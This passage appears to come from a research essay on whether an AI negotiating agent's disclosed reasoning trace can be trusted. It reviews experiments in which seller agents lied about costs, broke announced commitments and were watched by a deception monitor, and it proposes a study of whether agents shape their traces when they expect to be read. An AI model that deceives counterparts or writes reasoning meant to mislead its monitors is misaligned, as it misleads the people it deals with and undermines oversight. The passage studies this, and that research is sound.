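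Yao and colleagues found a more encouraging result in their game about shared resources, where both sides lose if they fail to coordinate. Giving a pair of models full details of each other's projects removed misunderstandings about what each side needed, and joint rewards rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. The models still broke commitments about as often, in 14.8% of rounds before and 13.8% after.

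### Agents that know someone may read their reasoning

In nearly all of these experiments, no counterpart read the agents' private text. GPT-5.2 had no reason to hide its plan to order the expensive meal, because the other diners would not see it. The high rate at which private plans revealed broken announcements therefore shows what agents write when they have no reason to hide their plans. GPT-5.2 might have written different plans if the other diners had been able to read them.

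Some evidence suggests that what agents write privately depends on whether they can talk to each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes games in which agents decide whether to attack each other, and compares their private logs with and without public messages. When they could exchange messages, the agents wrote less about the payoffs of a single round and more about reassurance, following through and the danger of "betraying" an established pattern. The logs stayed private, so the games didn't test the effect of disclosing them.

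Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for a version of their game that comes closer to revealed reasoning. In it, agents have no private scratchpad and are told that they have "NO private channel" and that the other side will see their full response. The experiments in the main part of the paper all used agents with private scratchpads, so their results don't show what removing the scratchpad does.

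Even with results, the version without a scratchpad would differ from disclosing a trace. In that version, an agent writes only its message and leaves out whatever it doesn't want to share. A seller that discloses a trace shows the buyer a second text, which the agent may have needed to reach its offer. Comparing the versions with and without a scratchpad would show whether agents bargain worse without a place to think, but not whether they think differently when someone is watching. A reasoning model might also keep writing hidden reasoning before its response, even if told it has no private channel.

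In a small test, Yao and colleagues told agents to begin each round by sharing their project details. In 20 games, the share of rounds in which the agents asked for more than the pool contained fell from 28.7% to 17.5%. Describing one's projects honestly in that game helps to avoid both sides getting nothing, but a seller with a cost of 30 has no such reason to reveal it.

One condition in Coffey and colleagues' car experiment comes closest to testing expected disclosure. They told some sellers that a third party might review their reasoning and messages in real time. The monitor was running whether or not sellers were told this.

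| Results from 100 negotiations each | Seller doesn't know about the monitor | Seller knows |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 59 | 44 |
| Warnings of deception | 103 | 109 |

Coffey and colleagues report no significance tests. By a standard calculation, a drop in deals this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the notice made no difference, while the small rise in warnings could easily be due to chance. So the notice probably changed how the sellers bargained, but there is no sign that it made them less deceptive or better at hiding the deception. In some cases, a seller gave up and admitted that it had been lying when it couldn't find a dishonest way to close the deal.

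The result is mildly reassuring for buyers because the sellers didn't clean up their reasoning in response to possible monitoring. But they probably had far less control over their traces than GPT-6 Astra, whose response to being monitored varied between OpenAI's tests. The sellers were also told only that a third party might look for deception. If they had been told that the buyer would read their reasoning and set its offer accordingly, they would have had a reason to make the reasoning persuasive.

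### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compared agents that expected the other side to read their traces with agents that didn't, while also varying whether the other side really read them. Such an experiment could use the running example, with researchers setting each seller's cost at random and assigning each pair of agents to one of four conditions:

| | Buyer doesn't see the trace | Buyer sees the trace |
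|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent expects privacy | Private trace | Trace read in secret |
| Seller's agent expects the buyer to read it | Trace withheld | Trace disclosed as expected |

Comparing the two conditions in which the buyer sees the trace would show whether traces become weaker or stronger evidence when the seller expects an audience, and by how much. Expecting an audience could also change the seller's prices and messages. The condition in which the trace is withheld tests for this, because any such change would appear even when the buyer doesn't see the trace.

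The results would depend on two numbers in each condition. Let *h* be the share of high-cost sellers whose traces convince the buyer that the cost is 70, and *f* the share of low-cost sellers whose traces do. If the buyer offers 85 when convinced and 65 otherwise, its average gain is

17.5 + 7.5*h* − 10*f*.

The buyer would average 17.5 by ignoring traces, so reading them pays only if *f* is below 0.75*h*.

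Suppose 90% of high-cost sellers and 10% of low-cost sellers convince a buyer that reads their traces in secret. The buyer then averages 23.25. If 80% of low-cost sellers convince it when they expect it to read the traces, its average falls to 16.25, which is less than it would get without reading them. These percentages are invented, but they show why a buyer can't decide how to use disclosed traces from results on private ones, however good those results are. With 200 low-cost sellers in a condition, the researchers could estimate *f*, the share that convince the buyer, to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 10% from 80%.

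The experiment would also need to vary the sellers' instructions. Some agents should be given only the facts, and others should also be told that their principal wants the highest possible price and that the buyer will base its offer on the trace. A commercial seller would presumably write the second kind of instruction. It would also run its agent more than once, so some sellers in the experiment should be able to generate twenty traces and choose which one to show.

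The researchers could also check whether buyers respond merely to having a trace by giving some of them one from a randomly chosen seller. If these buyers changed their offers as much as those who saw the real trace, the content of the traces wouldn't explain the change. Lorè and colleagues found a similar effect, in which filler text produced part of the effect of a real message.

The experiment needs more than one round of bargaining because both sides can learn. Buyers should find out the true cost after each sale and adjust how much they trust traces, and sellers should be able to revise their instructions after seeing which traces earned them 85. If *f* rose from 10% toward 75% over fifty rounds, an experiment that stopped after the first would make traces look much more credible than they would be in a real market.

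Outside researchers would have to use open-weight models because the leading providers don't release raw traces. They should pick models that differ in how well they control what they write. The providers could run the same experiment on their own closed models, such as Astra, and compare the raw traces with the summaries a buyer would normally get.
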